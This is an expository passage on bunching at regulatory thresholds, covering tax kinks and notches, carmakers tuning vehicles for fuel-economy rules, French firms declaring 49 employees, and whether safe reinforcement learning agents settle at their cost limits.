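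If some people treat a kink as a notch, Saez's formula overestimates the elasticity, because it counts their response to an imagined strong incentive as a response to the weak real one. Frictions lead the formula to underestimate the elasticity. A spike of a given size could therefore come from a few people who understood the rule or from people who overestimated what it would cost them.

Another mistake that can prevent bunching is responding to the average tax rate instead of the marginal rate, which economists call "ironing". People who do this hardly notice a kink, because the average rate rises only gradually beyond it.

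### When bunching is sharp

Across these studies, bunching tends to be sharper when people know the rule, control the amount it measures, have more to gain, have had longer to adjust, and have professional help. None of these factors predicts bunching in every case.

Notches attract more people than kinks because the stakes are higher. In Pakistan, the spike at 300,000 rupees, where the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, was larger than the one at 200,000, where it rose by 1 point. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* makes a related argument about labour supply, measuring frictions by how much people are willing to lose by not adjusting. It concludes that frictions have a much larger effect on estimates of how much people earn than on estimates of whether they work.

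But higher stakes do not always mean more people respond. The jump in tax was more than seven times as large at the 600,000-rupee threshold as at the 200,000-rupee one, yet 86 per cent of self-employed people stayed in the dominated region at the higher threshold, compared with 53 per cent at the lower. In Cyprus, the self-employed bunched most clearly at the top kink, where the rate rose from 25 to 30 per cent, and not at the first, where it rose from zero to 20.

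Control over reported income helps to explain why self-employed people bunch more than wage earners. In Pakistan, the two groups' elasticities differed much less than their spikes did, so most of the gap came from the share of people who did not move. In Cyprus, the self-employed had both lower adjustment costs and higher elasticities, so frictions explain only part of the difference there. About two-thirds of the bunching by Pakistani wage earners also appeared in the wages their employers reported, which suggests that some people changed what they earned rather than misreporting it.

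A Pakistani tax on companies shows that control over reported profit can matter a lot at a kink. In *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) studied a rule that made companies pay either 35 per cent of their profit or 0.5 per cent of their turnover, whichever was larger. A company with a turnover of 100 million rupees owed at least 500,000 rupees. If it had made a profit of 3 million, it could cut its tax from 1.05 million to 500,000 by overstating its costs until its reported profit fell to 1.43 million. Reporting an even lower profit saved nothing more.

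Companies bunched heavily at a profit of 1.43 per cent of turnover, although the kink gave them little reason to change what they produced. According to Waseem, whose thesis includes this study, the spike was absent in 2008, when the government suspended the rule. When the government doubled the turnover tax rate in 2010, a spike appeared at the new threshold of 2.86 per cent. These companies could adjust quickly because they needed only to report a different figure, whereas American workers near the earnings-test threshold took years to leave a kink that no longer mattered to them. Best and colleagues estimate that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income.

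In most of the studies, more people respond to the thresholds as time passes. Among self-employed Pakistanis who filed every year and did not report round numbers, the share in the ranges just below the thresholds rose from 25 per cent in 2006 to 32 per cent in 2009, while the share in dominated regions fell from 4.3 to 3.6 per cent. Learning may not be the only reason, because high inflation was pushing incomes through fixed thresholds in those years. Most people in a dominated region in 2006 had left by 2007, but about 11 per cent were in one again, roughly three times the rate for the whole group.

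Several findings suggest that lack of knowledge is one reason for that mistake. People who had filed returns in earlier years were much less likely to be in a dominated region, and so were people with the highest incomes. In the thesis, roughly 15 to 30 per cent of the self-employed non-rounders in dominated regions had calculated a tax bill that did not match the income they reported, compared with about 5 to 10 per cent of those in the ranges just below the thresholds. These findings do not prove that ignorance caused people to stay, since experienced filers may differ in other ways.

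Better evidence comes from Norway, where Kostøl and Myhre compared workers whose knowledge of a notch differed for reasons outside their control. According to Anagol and colleagues, Kostøl and Myhre attribute at least 30 per cent of the frictions there to imperfect knowledge of the tax system. Adjustment costs and limited control over earnings could account for much of the rest.

Better information could reduce bunching in some cases. If spotlighting explains the spike just below the earnings-test threshold, some better-informed people would see that earning a little more costs them almost nothing, and the spike would shrink.

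## How carmakers and employers respond to regulatory thresholds

A company can reach the favoured side of a threshold by changing what it makes, influencing how that is measured, or reporting a different figure. All three produce the same spike at the threshold. A tax return alone rarely shows which one happened, but for cars and workforces, researchers have used other evidence to find out, such as test results, vehicle weights and payroll records.

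### Tuning cars for the Gas Guzzler Tax

Carmakers themselves run the laboratory test behind the Gas Guzzler Tax, to government specifications. They drive a car through a city course and a highway course on a dynamometer, a treadmill for cars, and calculate its fuel use from the exhaust gases. In 2008 the tax applied to only 77 of the 1,248 combinations of engine and transmission on sale. These tended to be expensive, powerful cars that sold in small numbers.

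From 1991 to 2009, every step in the tax fell at a rating ending in .5. Sallee and Slemrod counted 150 taxed models with ratings ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 ending in .4, just on the higher-tax side. If the two endings were equally likely, a count of 150 or more out of 249 would come up about 7 times in 10,000. Fitting a curve to the whole distribution, to allow for its slope, hardly changes the number expected at .5. There was also an excess at .6, which Sallee and Slemrod attributed to the size of the available adjustments. A change that adds 0.2 miles per gallon takes a car from 14.4 to 14.6, and the carmaker may have no smaller change available.

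Among cars within two tenths of a notch, those that sold more were more likely to be on the favoured side, by about three percentage points for a doubling of sales. This makes sense if adjusting a car has a fixed cost, which a carmaker recovers more easily over many sales. A lower tax also raises sales by making a car cheaper, but that would explain the difference only if buyers were extraordinarily sensitive to price. The exceptions were ultra-luxury cars with very low ratings, whose buyers may not notice a few hundred dollars or may even take a low rating as a sign of high performance.

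The size of the tax saving made no detectable difference among the models that paid the tax. But a car that reaches the top threshold, 22.5 miles per gallon, escapes the tax altogether, saving $1,000, and also loses the gas guzzler label. Sallee and Slemrod's fitted curve for 1998 to 2007 predicts that 57 per cent of the cars within one mile per gallon of that threshold would be above it, but 82 per cent were. These figures imply that more than half of the cars that would have fallen just short had moved across.

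Two comparison groups make it unlikely that an engineering quirk favours ratings ending in .5. Light trucks, which include pickups, vans and sport-utility vehicles, have always been exempt from the tax, and their ratings show no excess at .5, even in the range where a car would be taxed. The ratings of cars too efficient to owe the tax show no excess there either.

Carmakers mostly reach the favoured side of a notch by altering the car late in its development. Sallee and Slemrod describe two stages. Engine size, body shape and transmission type are settled years ahead, when nobody knows the exact rating. A few months before production, prototype tests show how close the car is to a notch, and engineers can still make small changes, such as using lighter parts, reprogramming the engine, switching to lower-friction lubricants, changing the tyres, or adding a spoiler or panels that smooth the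 airflow under the car.

Manipulating the test itself is harder. A carmaker can repeat a test and hope for a better result, but it must report every valid test and average them. It can also build more of a lighter version of the model, since versions of different weights share one rating, but that is expensive. Sallee and Slemrod could not tell from the count of ratings which method a carmaker used, so they relied on press reports and on conversations with officials and people who had worked in the industry.

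Even a real change to the car may do little outside the laboratory. Some cars with manual gearboxes have a device that forces the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe carmakers install it to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits that claim to disable it. A car fitted with one of these kits no longer matches its rating.

Carmakers could also avoid the tax by making light trucks, which were exempt. In the mid-1980s, as the tax began to reach cars rated as high as 20 miles per gallon, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 fell steeply, while the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. In earlier work, Sallee interprets this as carmakers designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. Because the tax did not cover those vehicles, a count of taxed cars near the notches misses this response, however large it was.

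The steps also make the tax a poor way to save fuel. Its average rate is about $800 per mile per gallon, so a smooth tax would reward each tenth of a mile per gallon with $80. With an $800 step at each .5, a carmaker instead gets $800 for the tenth that crosses a step and nothing for the others. Some carmakers will spend several hundred dollars per car on an improvement worth $80 to society, while others pass up cheap improvements that cross no step. Sallee and Slemrod estimate that the late adjustments produced a net loss of $10.50 per car sold, compared with a gain of about $2.70 under a smooth tax.

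### Canadian rebates and rounded labels

The Canadian government gave carmakers little warning when it introduced taxes and rebates based on fuel consumption in March 2007. Buyers of the most efficient vehicles received between $1,000 and $2,000, and buyers of the least efficient paid up to $4,000. Both the rebate and the tax jumped at set fuel-consumption thresholds. Carmakers had already designed and rated their 2007 models, but most of the 2008 models would not go into production until the autumn. Comparing the two model years therefore shows what carmakers did with a few months' notice.

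Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years. Only 46 changed their tax or rebate status, 41 moving to a better category and 5 to a worse one. A general improvement in fuel economy could explain some of that imbalance, so they looked at models that had been within 0.3 litres per 100 kilometres of a better category in 2007. Of those whose consumption changed, 26 ended up exactly at the notch or one tenth beyond it, and three fell short of it by two tenths or less.

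Models that needed to improve by 0.3 litres or less to reach a better category were also about twice as likely as other models to improve by at least 0.3 litres (28 per cent against 14). Carmakers had little notice, so these were probably small mechanical changes of the kind made for the American tax.

A threshold can attract bunching even when no money depends on it directly. American law requires every new car to carry a label showing its city and highway fuel economy in large type, rounded to whole miles per gallon, so 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 as 30. Of the unrounded ratings within a tenth of a mile per gallon of a rounding point, between 54 and 56 per cent were on the side that rounds up. The samples contain about 1,400 ratings each, so chance would rarely produce even this modest excess over half.

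The excess was larger at Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. Foreign carmakers sell a smaller share of their output in the United States, so they may have less reason to adjust a car to an American label. The three domestic companies also had long practice in fine-tuning fuel economy, because the federal minimum for the average car they sold was often binding for them.

### Heavier cars in Japan

In the American and Canadian schemes, carmakers responded mainly by making small improvements in the quantity the government cared about. Japan's fuel-economy standards gave them a reason to make cars heavier instead, because the target falls in steps as a car's weight rises. Until 2010, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one of 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5. A manufacturer could therefore cut the target for a 1,510-kilogram car by almost a fifth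 by adding 10 kilograms.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, use this scheme to study rules in which compliance depends on an attribute other than the one the rule is meant to change. Each manufacturer must meet a target for the average car it sells and cannot buy credits from competitors that do better than required. The data cover every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 configurations a year.

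Car weights bunch at or just above each threshold, which is the side the rules favour. The data record weight to the nearest 10 kilograms, and the excess is confined to the single 10-kilogram band that starts at each threshold. When the government introduced new standards with different thresholds in 2009, the bunching moved to the new thresholds, as it had in Denmark when the top tax threshold moved.

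Ito and Sallee measured the excess with the polynomial method and assumed that the extra cars at each threshold came from the weight class directly below it. Any car that moved up two classes gained more weight than this assumes, so the estimated weight gains are probably too low. The table gives results for some thresholds.

| Period | Threshold | Target below and above it, km per litre | Cars at the threshold, as a multiple of the number expected | Average weight added |
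|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | 1,270 kg | 16 and 13 | 2.5 | 147 kg |
| 2001–2008 | 1,520 kg | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 | 115 kg |
| 2001–2008 | 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 | 121 kg |
| 2009–2013 | 1,540 kg | 14.4 and 13.2 | 2.7 | 62 kg |
| 2009–2013 | 1,660 kg | 13.2 and 12.2 | 4.1 | 65 kg |

The gains look smaller in the later period partly because the new weight classes were narrower and the method assumes that no car moves by more than one class. Overall, about 10 per cent of cars on the Japanese market had gained weight to reach a threshold, by an average of 110 kilograms.

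The distribution of car weights has no obvious hole below the thresholds, although a notch should produce one. Ito and Sallee infer from this that the heavier cars came from all parts of the weight class below. The missing hole also means that many cars stayed just below a threshold, even though a little more weight would have earned them an easier target. Some of their manufacturers may already have been meeting the standard, in which case it did not constrain them.

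In this case the firms made their cars heavier, which increased fuel use and so worked against the purpose of the standards. The added weight also made the cars more dangerous to other people. Ito and Sallee used an American estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the probability that a car is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points. For 110 kilograms, or about 242 pounds, the increase is about 0.022 points. Multiplied by $9.3 million, the value they place on a life, this comes to $2,026 for each car that gained weight. With about 500,000 such cars a year, the cost is about $1 billion a year, which corresponds to roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

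This calculation is rough. It applies an American relationship between car weight and deaths to Japanese roads, and it leaves out the cost of the extra fuel. An earlier draft by Ito and Sallee put the cost at about $1,500 per car and $700 million a year.

Japan's weight classes are the clearest measured case of the displacement prediction, though they differ from the cauldron and heroin examples, where the pressure moves to something the rule ignores. Japanese regulators recorded weight, but only to decide which fuel-economy target applied to a car, and nobody meant to encourage heavier cars. Because the targets changed at set weights, the displacement produced spikes in the number of cars at those weights, which researchers could measure.

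The weight that Japanese carmakers added would have been much harder to detect without those thresholds. Since 2012, the American standards have set an easier target for cars with a larger footprint, the rectangle between the four tyres. The 2012 target was 36.2 miles per gallon for a small Honda Fit and 29.4 for a Chrysler 300. This gives carmakers the same kind of reason to enlarge their cars as Japanese ones had to add weight, but the target falls smoothly as footprint rises, so they have no reason to cluster at particular sizes. Ito and Sallee cite an engineering simulation by Whitefoot and Skerlos which predicts that larger footprints will be a major part of the industry's response, but a bunching study could not test that prediction.

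Regulators set easier targets for heavier cars to even out the cost of improving fuel economy. If every car must reach the same fuel economy, the last improvement costs far more on a large car than on a small one, and the industry as a whole spends more than it needs to. In a later version of their paper, Ito and Sallee (2015) simulated the Japanese market and found that weight-based targets did better than a single target for all cars when manufacturers could not trade credits. A single target with trading did better still, because it evened out the costs without rewarding weight. Distorted vehicle weights accounted for 30 per cent of the cost of the weight-based policy.

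The simulation uses evidence from a subsidy that Japan introduced in 2009. Buyers received about $1,000 for any model that met the new standard for its weight class ahead of time, so a manufacturer could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight, or both. Most models that gained the subsidy became heavier and more fuel-efficient, and they usually ended up just above the cutoff.

The practice continued after the period that Ito and Sallee studied. In *Unintended Consequences of Japan's EcoCar Policies*, Okajima, Okajima and colleagues (2026) used monthly data from 2005 to 2021 and a model of how buyers choose between cars. They estimate that car models whose manufacturers had raised their weight past a threshold gained 31 per cent in relative market share. By their calculation, the manipulation added 102,771 sales of these cars and took only 3,707 sales from cars that complied without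 it. Most of the extra sales were therefore additional cars on the road, which raised carbon dioxide emissions by 133,162 tons. These figures depend on the model's prediction of what people would have bought otherwise, whereas the spikes in weight are visible in the raw data.

### French companies with 49 employees

Exemptions for small firms, like Japan's weight classes, make regulation depend on an attribute other than the one the rule is meant to change. A rule on pollution or the treatment of workers, for example, may apply only to firms above a certain size. Ito and Sallee list earlier studies of how firms respond, with mixed results. Sneeringer and Key found that American livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit below which federal regulation is milder. Becker and Henderson found that firms moved to counties with looser clean-air rules, but not that they adjusted their size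 to escape the rules.

The best-known case is France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A company of that size must set up a works council, which represents employees and has its own budget. It must also create a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers. In tax records, far more companies report 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the sizes of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and each firm hires until another worker would add less than the wage. Firm sizes in most countries follow a power law, so the number of firms falls in a straight line as size rises when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. If the laws act as a tax on labour that starts at 50 employees, the line should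 have a bulge just below 50 and a valley just above it, then continue at a lower level because larger firms also hire fewer people when each one costs more.

French tax data show all three. The estimated tax, 2.3 per cent of labour costs, depends mainly on how much lower the line is for larger firms. Garicano and colleagues then estimated the lost output by calculating how the tax would affect wages and jobs across the economy. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 per cent of GDP. Because minimum-wage law and union agreements hold up French wages, it would be 3.4 per cent, mostly from higher unemployment. Small firms gain because they pay lower wages and escape the rules, and workers lose most.

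Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2017) put the tax at 3.5 per cent of labour costs in transport and 0.8 per cent in business services in *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, a summary for the Banque de France. They also describe other ways companies limit their headcount. Some employ fewer part-timers so that each worker does more hours, some hire more skilled staff or invest more in machinery, and some split into several legal entities, each below the threshold. These are further cases of displacement, since the rules count heads. The researchers calculate that these strategies do not reduce the overall cost much.

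### What the payroll records show

French employers report their own headcounts on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared these figures with social security records, which list every employee's start date, end date and hours. Employers can't easily falsify those records, because payroll software generates the declarations and errors can bring heavy fines. Askenazy and colleagues used the social security records to calculate the headcount each firm should have reported on its tax return, which is the average of its headcounts at the end of each quarter.

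The spike at 49 and the lasting drop in the number of firms from 50 upwards disappeared, and the distribution of firm sizes was relatively smooth across the threshold.

Many firms miscount their employees, and only 10 to 20 per cent of firms with 30 to 70 employees declared exactly the number in the payroll data. Around the threshold of 50 employees, however, the share of firms that declared too few rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on, so that they declared 49. Even some firms with more than 70 employees declared 49.

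Askenazy and colleagues tested whether the declared figures might be right and the reconstruction too imprecise to show a real spike. If so, the reconstruction's errors should run in both directions. Some firms that truly had 49 employees would appear in it with 48, so an unusual number of firms at 48 would seem to have declared one employee too many. The researchers found no such pattern.

*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), explains why companies risk little by declaring a false headcount on their tax returns. The headcount does not affect the tax bill, so tax inspectors have no reason to check it and an error brings no tax penalty. Labour inspectors do not use it either, because labour law counts full-time equivalents over many months. That number is hard to calculate, and employees and unions cannot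 get the information they would need to do it. They can find the declared headcount on commercial websites, which publish it as a size class. A union looking for companies that should have a works council will search there and pass over the ones that declare 49.

Compliance follows the number of employees a company declares. The share of single-site companies with a works council the following year jumps from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared number passes 49. Askenazy and colleagues found practically no jump at 50 when they sorted such companies by full-time equivalents, the measure in the law. Profit-sharing payments show the same pattern. Companies that declare exactly 50 employees are less likely to have a works council than those that declare 51, perhaps because some managers think the obligation starts at 51.

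So the French firms mainly changed the number of employees they declared. The estimate of lost output treats the declared sizes as real, but a company with 53 employees that declares 49 has not given up any production. Garicano and colleagues found that firms just below the threshold were unusually productive, as their model predicts, but under-declaration could also produce this result. Dividing the output of 53 people by 49 makes each of them look about 8 per cent more productive. The lower line for larger firms, which is the main evidence for the 2.3 per cent tax, also comes from the declared figures.

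Garicano and colleagues had argued that employers could not cheat in their tax declarations. They report that their results hold when the model lets employers evade the rules, but the strategies in their summary, such as longer hours and splitting the company, are real changes to the business. Askenazy and colleagues do not offer an alternative to the 3.4 per cent figure, and conclude only that the cost may be smaller than such studies suggest.

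A firm that declares 49 employees might hold back from hiring, because 49 becomes less plausible as the true number rises. Askenazy and colleagues also compared firms with 50 to 55 actual employees that declared fewer than 50 with firms of the same size that declared 50 or more. The under-declaring firms were slightly smaller and stayed so, but the gap did not widen afterwards. The comparison gives no sign that they stopped growing, though it is weaker evidence than the payroll records because the two groups had already differed in other ways for five to ten years.

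A 2019 French law relaxed the threshold so that some obligations, including profit-sharing, apply only after a company has exceeded it for five years in a row. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the authorities could instead check firm sizes against payroll data. Companies could then stay below 50 only by employing fewer people or splitting up, and a spike at 49 in the payroll records would show how many did so.

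## Whether AI systems trained under constraints operate at the limit

In the French data, the spike at 49 employees came mostly from what companies declared, not from how many people they employed. Data from simulated robots is less open to doubt because the simulator counts every breach of a rule. Researchers who train such robots under an explicit limit publish both the limit and how much of it each robot used, so their results directly test the prediction that systems trained under constraints operate at the limit.

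These robots learn by reinforcement learning. A program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a cost each time it does something unwanted. Its task is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a cost limit.

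In a typical task, a robot earns reward for reaching goals scattered over a floor and incurs cost for entering the hazards between them. Each run, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and the average cost per episode may be at most 25. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a robot trained to ignore cost drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a robot trained under the limit went around most of them and reached 31.

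Many training methods enforce a limit by multiplying the constrained quantity by a penalty weight and subtracting the result from the reward. The weight rises while the average of that quantity is above the limit and falls, to no lower than zero, while the average is below it. Unlike a tax rate, which stays where the government sets it, the weight keeps changing until the agent's average settles at the limit or the weight reaches zero.

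### The boundary theorem

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the limit prediction in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the constraint is binding, meaning that at least one policy respects the limit but no policy with the highest possible reward does. Every policy that earns the most reward among the permitted ones then has an average cost exactly equal to the limit.

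The proof mixes two policies. Let the limit be 25, and suppose the best permitted policy has a cost of 15 and a reward of 10. Let the highest-reward policy, which breaks the limit, have a cost of 65 and a reward of 30. Its reward must be above 10, because otherwise the first policy would be a highest-reward policy that respects the limit, which the theorem's condition rules out.

Now let an agent choose at random before each episode, following the first policy four times in five and the second policy one time in five. On average it gets

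cost: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25

reward: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14

The mixture respects the limit and earns 14, so the policy that earns 10 was not the best permitted one.

The same steps defeat any permitted policy with a cost below the limit. Write d for the limit, C for the cost of the permitted policy and C′ for the cost of the highest-reward policy. The share of episodes that the agent can give to the highest-reward policy is

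w = (d − C)/(C′ − C)

Whenever C is below d, this share is positive, and any positive share raises the reward. A policy that leaves some of its allowance unused therefore cannot be the best.

The argument still has a gap because the theorem concerns stationary policies, which choose each action from the current situation alone and so cannot depend on a coin toss made before the episode. Fan and colleagues close the gap with the occupancy measure, a list of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Average reward and average cost are linear functions of this list. The average of two such lists always belongs to some stationary policy, so some stationary policy has a cost of 25 and a reward of 14.

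In the tax model, convex preferences ensured that a person stopped at the threshold instead of jumping over it. Here averaging has the same effect, so the theorem needs no assumption about how reward rises with cost. The theorem applies only to the limit that the designers wrote down, not to the extreme outcomes elsewhere that Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation.

An agent that follows the best policy for a limit of 15 half the time and the best policy for a limit of 35 the other half has an average cost of at most 25. The best reward at 25 must therefore be at least the average of the best rewards at 15 and 35, so tightening the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much reward as loosening it from 25 to 35 gains. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents under these three limits and found that the loss was much larger than the gain. An exact optimizer would show this pattern, but so would a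 training method that works less well under tight limits.

### What the theorem assumes

The limit must apply to the average cost across episodes. If it instead capped each episode's cost at 25, the mixture would break it in one episode out of five. The best permitted policy might then have a cost of 15 in every episode, leaving the remaining 10 unused.

The agent must also be able to follow any stationary policy. Real agents are neural networks of a fixed size, which can represent only some policies. If the two policies in the example were the only ones available and the agent could not mix them, the best permitted policy would have a cost of 15. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds for a restricted set of policies if that set contains one as good as the best permitted policy overall.

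The theorem describes the exact optimum, while training improves a policy in small steps and can stop before reaching it. Fan and colleagues show that a small step towards the limit raises reward when the changes that increase cost also increase reward. Otherwise, small steps may not lead an agent to use the rest of its allowance, even if a very different policy would use all of it and earn more.

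The theorem also gives later costs less weight than earlier ones, as is usual in reinforcement learning, while published results report unweighted totals per episode. Even an exactly optimal agent's reported total might therefore differ somewhat from 25.

### Averages and single episodes

An agent whose average cost is at the limit will usually exceed it in many episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own safety guarantee covers the expected cost, not every run. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, below the limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

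Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. In most cases the average over all episodes also exceeded the limit. One method had an overall average of 19, within the limit, but its worst-tenth average was 139 and it earned very little reward. On a block-pushing task, a method built to control the worst episodes had an overall average of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204.

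Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. Reward fell towards zero before the worst episodes came within the limit. But in simulated running tasks, several methods kept even the worst episodes within the limit and still earned high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ in how often an episode can be both safe and rewarding.

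Two agents with the same average overshoot can also differ in how often they exceed a limit and by how much. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that must work within a cost budget. In one task, one agent exceeded its budget in 18 per cent of episodes, by about 12 units each time, and another did so in 36 per cent, by about 6 units. Averaged over all episodes, both overshot by about 2.2 units.

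Fuel-economy standards for the average car work similarly, since a carmaker can meet them while selling some cars that fall far short. Under an average limit, single episodes need not cluster at 25 even if the agent uses its allowance exactly. A test for bunching would instead count how many trained agents have averages close to 25.

### How close trained agents come to the limit

Researchers have compared methods on shared tasks since at least 2019, when the Safety Gym benchmark appeared, and many now use its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues built a much faster simulator with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and trained each method ten times on each. Five of the methods put more weight on reducing cost while average cost is above the limit and less while it is below. The table shows their final average costs at the easiest level, along with that of PPO, a standard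 method that ignores cost. The limit was 25.

| Task | PPO (ignores cost) | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 100.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 84.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 21.3 |
| Push a block to a goal | 227.7 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Circle a point inside a boundary | 45.0 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 32.5 | 24.7 |
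| Run below a speed limit | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 | 29.0 |
| Walk with some legs raised | 59.5 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Walk without stepping on hazards | 15.0 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Walk under a low ceiling | 20.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Across all three levels of the first four tasks, 47 of the 60 results for these five methods are within two units of 25. PPO's closest result on those tasks was 45. This is close to bunching in the economists' sense. PPO's results show what happens without the limit, so there is no need to estimate the counterfactual by fitting a curve.

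One other method in the study serves as something like a placebo group, because it subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight and never uses the limit of 25. On the same four tasks, its final costs ranged from 9.3 to 418, and none was within two units of 25. A fixed weight sets no threshold, so it gives the agent no reason to stop at any particular cost.

Results on the four walking and running tasks did not pile up at the limit of 25. None of the 60 was within two units of it. In three of the twelve combinations of task and level, the limit did not bind, because even PPO stayed within it. In the other nine, 42 of the 45 results were more than five units below the limit and three were above it.

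On some of these tasks, using the whole allowance would have added little reward. In the leg-raising task at the easiest level, the PPOLag agents earned a reward of 15.5 at a cost of 9.6, and PPO earned 16.8 at a cost of 59.5. Mixing them as in the proof, with PPO in about 31 per cent of episodes, would use the limit exactly but raise the reward only to 15.9. Under the theorem, the best policy is at the limit, but policies that stop short of it may lose little reward.

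In other cases, training failed to find a better permitted policy. In the low-ceiling task at the easiest level, PPO, which ignores the limit, earned a reward of 5,230 and still stayed within it. The five methods that took account of the limit earned between 1,847 and 3,717, with constraint costs of 5 to 8. The starting point also matters. On the hardest level of the stepping task, agents that Tomilin and colleagues first trained without a limit later used more of their allowance than agents trained under the limit from the beginning.

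### Moving the limit

The best evidence that Danish taxpayers were responding to the tax was that the spike moved when the threshold did. Researchers can run the same test on trained agents by changing the limit. *SGPC* (2026) compares five existing methods with two new ones, SAC-SGPC and TD3-SGPC, on a goal-reaching task under three limits. The table shows final average costs.

| Method | Limit 25 | Limit 15 | Limit 5 |
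|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 21.3 | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| TD3-Lag | 24.1 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| SAC-PID | 26.5 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| TD3-PID | 23.1 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| CVPO | 24.9 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
| SAC-SGPC | 12.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| TD3-SGPC | 9.6 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

The existing methods' costs fell as the limit fell, though not always to the same fraction of the limit. Where the average cost was near 25, the standard deviation across episodes was about 25, so single episodes varied widely.

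The gain from using a larger allowance was small here as well. CVPO's reward was 26.8 under a limit of 25 and 25.8 under a limit of 5. Danish wage earners mostly ignored a kink when little money was at stake, but these agents followed the limit even where it hardly affected their reward.

### What a cost at the limit proves

The likely reason is that the training method itself steers cost towards the limit. A penalty weight that rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it can hold average cost near 25, whether or not the agent is good at its task.

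Several results fit this explanation. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared up to 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the goal-reaching task, CPPO-PID ended with a reward of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, while the paper's own method ended with a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. In the block-pushing task of Tomilin and colleagues, changing one general learning setting raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed between 24.6 and 24.9.

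*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) contains an even clearer case, in which a version of the penalty method ended with costs between 18.5 and 20.8 on six tasks with a limit of 20. On two of those tasks its reward was close to zero, even though it had used nearly all of its allowance.

Operating at the limit is weak evidence that an agent is a strong optimizer. The theorem shows that an exact optimum lies at the limit, but a training method can push mediocre agents there too.

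High-performing agents can also stop well short of the limit. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues on a simulated humanoid task, the agent with the highest reward among those within the limit had a cost of 18.0, leaving more than a quarter of the allowance unused. The two new methods in *SGPC* use a second penalty whose weight never falls, so the agent is still penalized for cost when it is within the limit. On the goal-reaching task, TD3-SGPC earned almost the same reward as TD3-Lag (23.3 against 23.5) at a much lower cost (9.6 against 24.1). TD3-SGPC was designed to stop costs from swinging back and forth across the limit, so the gap works as a buffer.

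Fan and colleagues designed their method to keep cost near the limit. Each training step has two parts. One raises reward without changing cost, to a first approximation. The other pushes cost towards the limit from either side, with a force proportional to the distance, so it raises cost when the agent is below the limit. In a test on one goal-reaching task, their method stayed near the limit and earned the most reward, while two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well below the limit.

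The result shows that an agent can gain by using more of its allowance, at least on that task. It doesn't show that agents drift to the limit on their own, since the method pushes them there. It also doesn't show that CRPO always stops short, since CRPO ended at a cost of 24.8 on the harder version of the task built by Tomilin and colleagues.

Some agents are still above the limit after training. With a limit of 25, SAC-Lag's average cost on the goal-reaching task was 48 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests and 21.3 in those in *SGPC*. Training lasted one million steps in the first set of tests and three million in the second, which may explain part of the gap. Bunching in Cyprus also took several years to build up after a reform.

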